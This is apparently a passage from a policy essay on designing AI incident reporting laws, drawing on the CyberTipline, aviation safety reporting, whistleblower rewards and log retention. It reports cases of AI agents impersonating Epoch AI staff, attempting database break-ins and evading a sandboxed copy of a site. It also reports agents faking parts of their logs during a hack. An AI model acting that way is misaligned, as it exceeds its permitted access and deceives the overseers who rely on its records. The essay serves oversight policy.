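The CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, shows what can go wrong with a duty to report. US law requires online platforms to send it any child sexual abuse material they find, with fines of up to $850,000 the first time a large platform knowingly fails to report and up to $1 million after that. The center passes the reports to police.

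In 2023 the CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports and escalated about 64,000 of them, less than 0.2%, as urgent. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found in 2024 that police struggled to tell which reports to pursue first, partly because platforms left out important details. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline to warn that over-reporting could overwhelm an AI coordinator.

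US law requires online platforms to report the child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. Facebook sent 17.8 million reports in 2023 and Apple sent 267. Apple's services are different, but much of the gap reflects how hard each company looked. If an AI reporting law had the same design, the developers that monitored their models best would file the most reports and get the worst publicity.

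Frontier developers would probably not send millions of reports, because there are few such developers and their incidents are harder to identify automatically than known illegal images. But the volume would depend on what triggers a report. When Anthropic searched its old test runs, an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A company worried about fines might forward every flagged transcript unless the law let it review them first.

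A wider reporting duty would also apply to many more companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want independent reporting to cover open models and AI agents too. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The danger is real, but a single office could not investigate every faulty agent.

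NASA handles more than 100,000 aviation reports a year by sorting them. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and staff combine reports about the same event. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. An AI coordinator could sort reports the same way if it had enough staff who understood them.

### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about an incident long before the public does, as OpenAI's security team did with the Medicare breach. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

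California's SB 53 now forbids retaliation against certain employees who warn the authorities, or a manager able to act, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on a product team may not be protected. A more general California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, but reaching a capability threshold may not break any law. The EU AI Office has also run a channel for anonymous tips since November 2025.

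Rewards may work better than protection alone. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. That scheme can't be copied directly for AI because the penalties are too small. A 30% share of California's maximum fine would be $300,000, and many senior researchers would not risk their careers for that.

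A confidential channel to technically skilled officials reduces the two risks behind the main objection to whistleblowing, which is that a whistleblower could misread a test or leak dangerous details. But employees can't report what nobody has noticed, and in most of the 2026 incidents it took longer to notice the problem than to report it afterwards.

### Detection from outside

A company has less to gain from staying silent about an incident if the other party involved is likely to publish an account of it. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October, when the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for non-existent answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They impersonated its staff and tried to break into its database. Trajectory redirected them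 to a local copy of the site, but twice they recognised the copy and returned to the real site.

Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November, although no law required them to. Trajectory's account disclosed an embarrassing gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely attributes this openness to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish, but accepts that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open.

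This pressure works only when a victim notices an intrusion and can trace it. GovAI recommends more reliable attribution, which would help with the tracing. For example, developers could route their agents' traffic through addresses that website owners can look up, although an agent that escapes onto someone else's server could avoid using those addresses. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect that an unreleased model has reached a capability threshold.

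### Keeping the evidence

An investigator needs records of what an agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that investigators in aviation, health care and industry can find root causes because they have detailed data on accidents and near misses. For AI agents, it recommends preserving activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the agent used.

How long a company keeps its logs matters as much as what is in them. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 break-in until August, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have found nothing. Online platforms once had to keep material they reported to the CyberTipline for only 90 days, but Congress extended this to a year in 2024 because investigations were taking longer than 90 days. Keeping logs for a year would have covered every delay in the 2026 incidents described here.

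The objections to storing logs for longer are cost and privacy, since logs of a released model may contain customers' conversations. A law could require longer storage for logs of internal tests, which contain less personal information, and most of the 2026 break-ins came from such tests. Developers also have to store the logs where agents can't alter them, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs during the Hugging Face hack.

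### Independent investigation

Mandatory investigation would give outsiders access to those logs without an invitation. They could also choose which period to examine, which METR and Redwood Research could not do at OpenAI. A company might also make its first report more honest if it knew that outsiders would later compare the report with the evidence.

Aviation again provides a model, because federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less reason to fear that plaintiffs will use the Board's conclusions against them, and victims can still gather their own evidence.

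A practical objection is that few people outside the developers can reconstruct what a swarm of agents did, so the law should reserve full investigations for the most serious cases. Investigations also do little good if nobody else can read the findings. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports complaints that national agencies publish too few of their accident reports to produce safety recommendations.

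Authorities can also fail to act on warnings they already have. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In the previous three years or so, helicopters and airliners had been recorded flying close to each other there more than 15,000 times. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* (2026) concluded that the FAA and the Army had not adequately identified and addressed long-standing weaknesses in how they managed such hazards, and that some of the dangers remained almost two years later. GovAI's seventh recommendation is meant to prevent this kind of failure in AI by having someone check that developers have made the fixes they promised.
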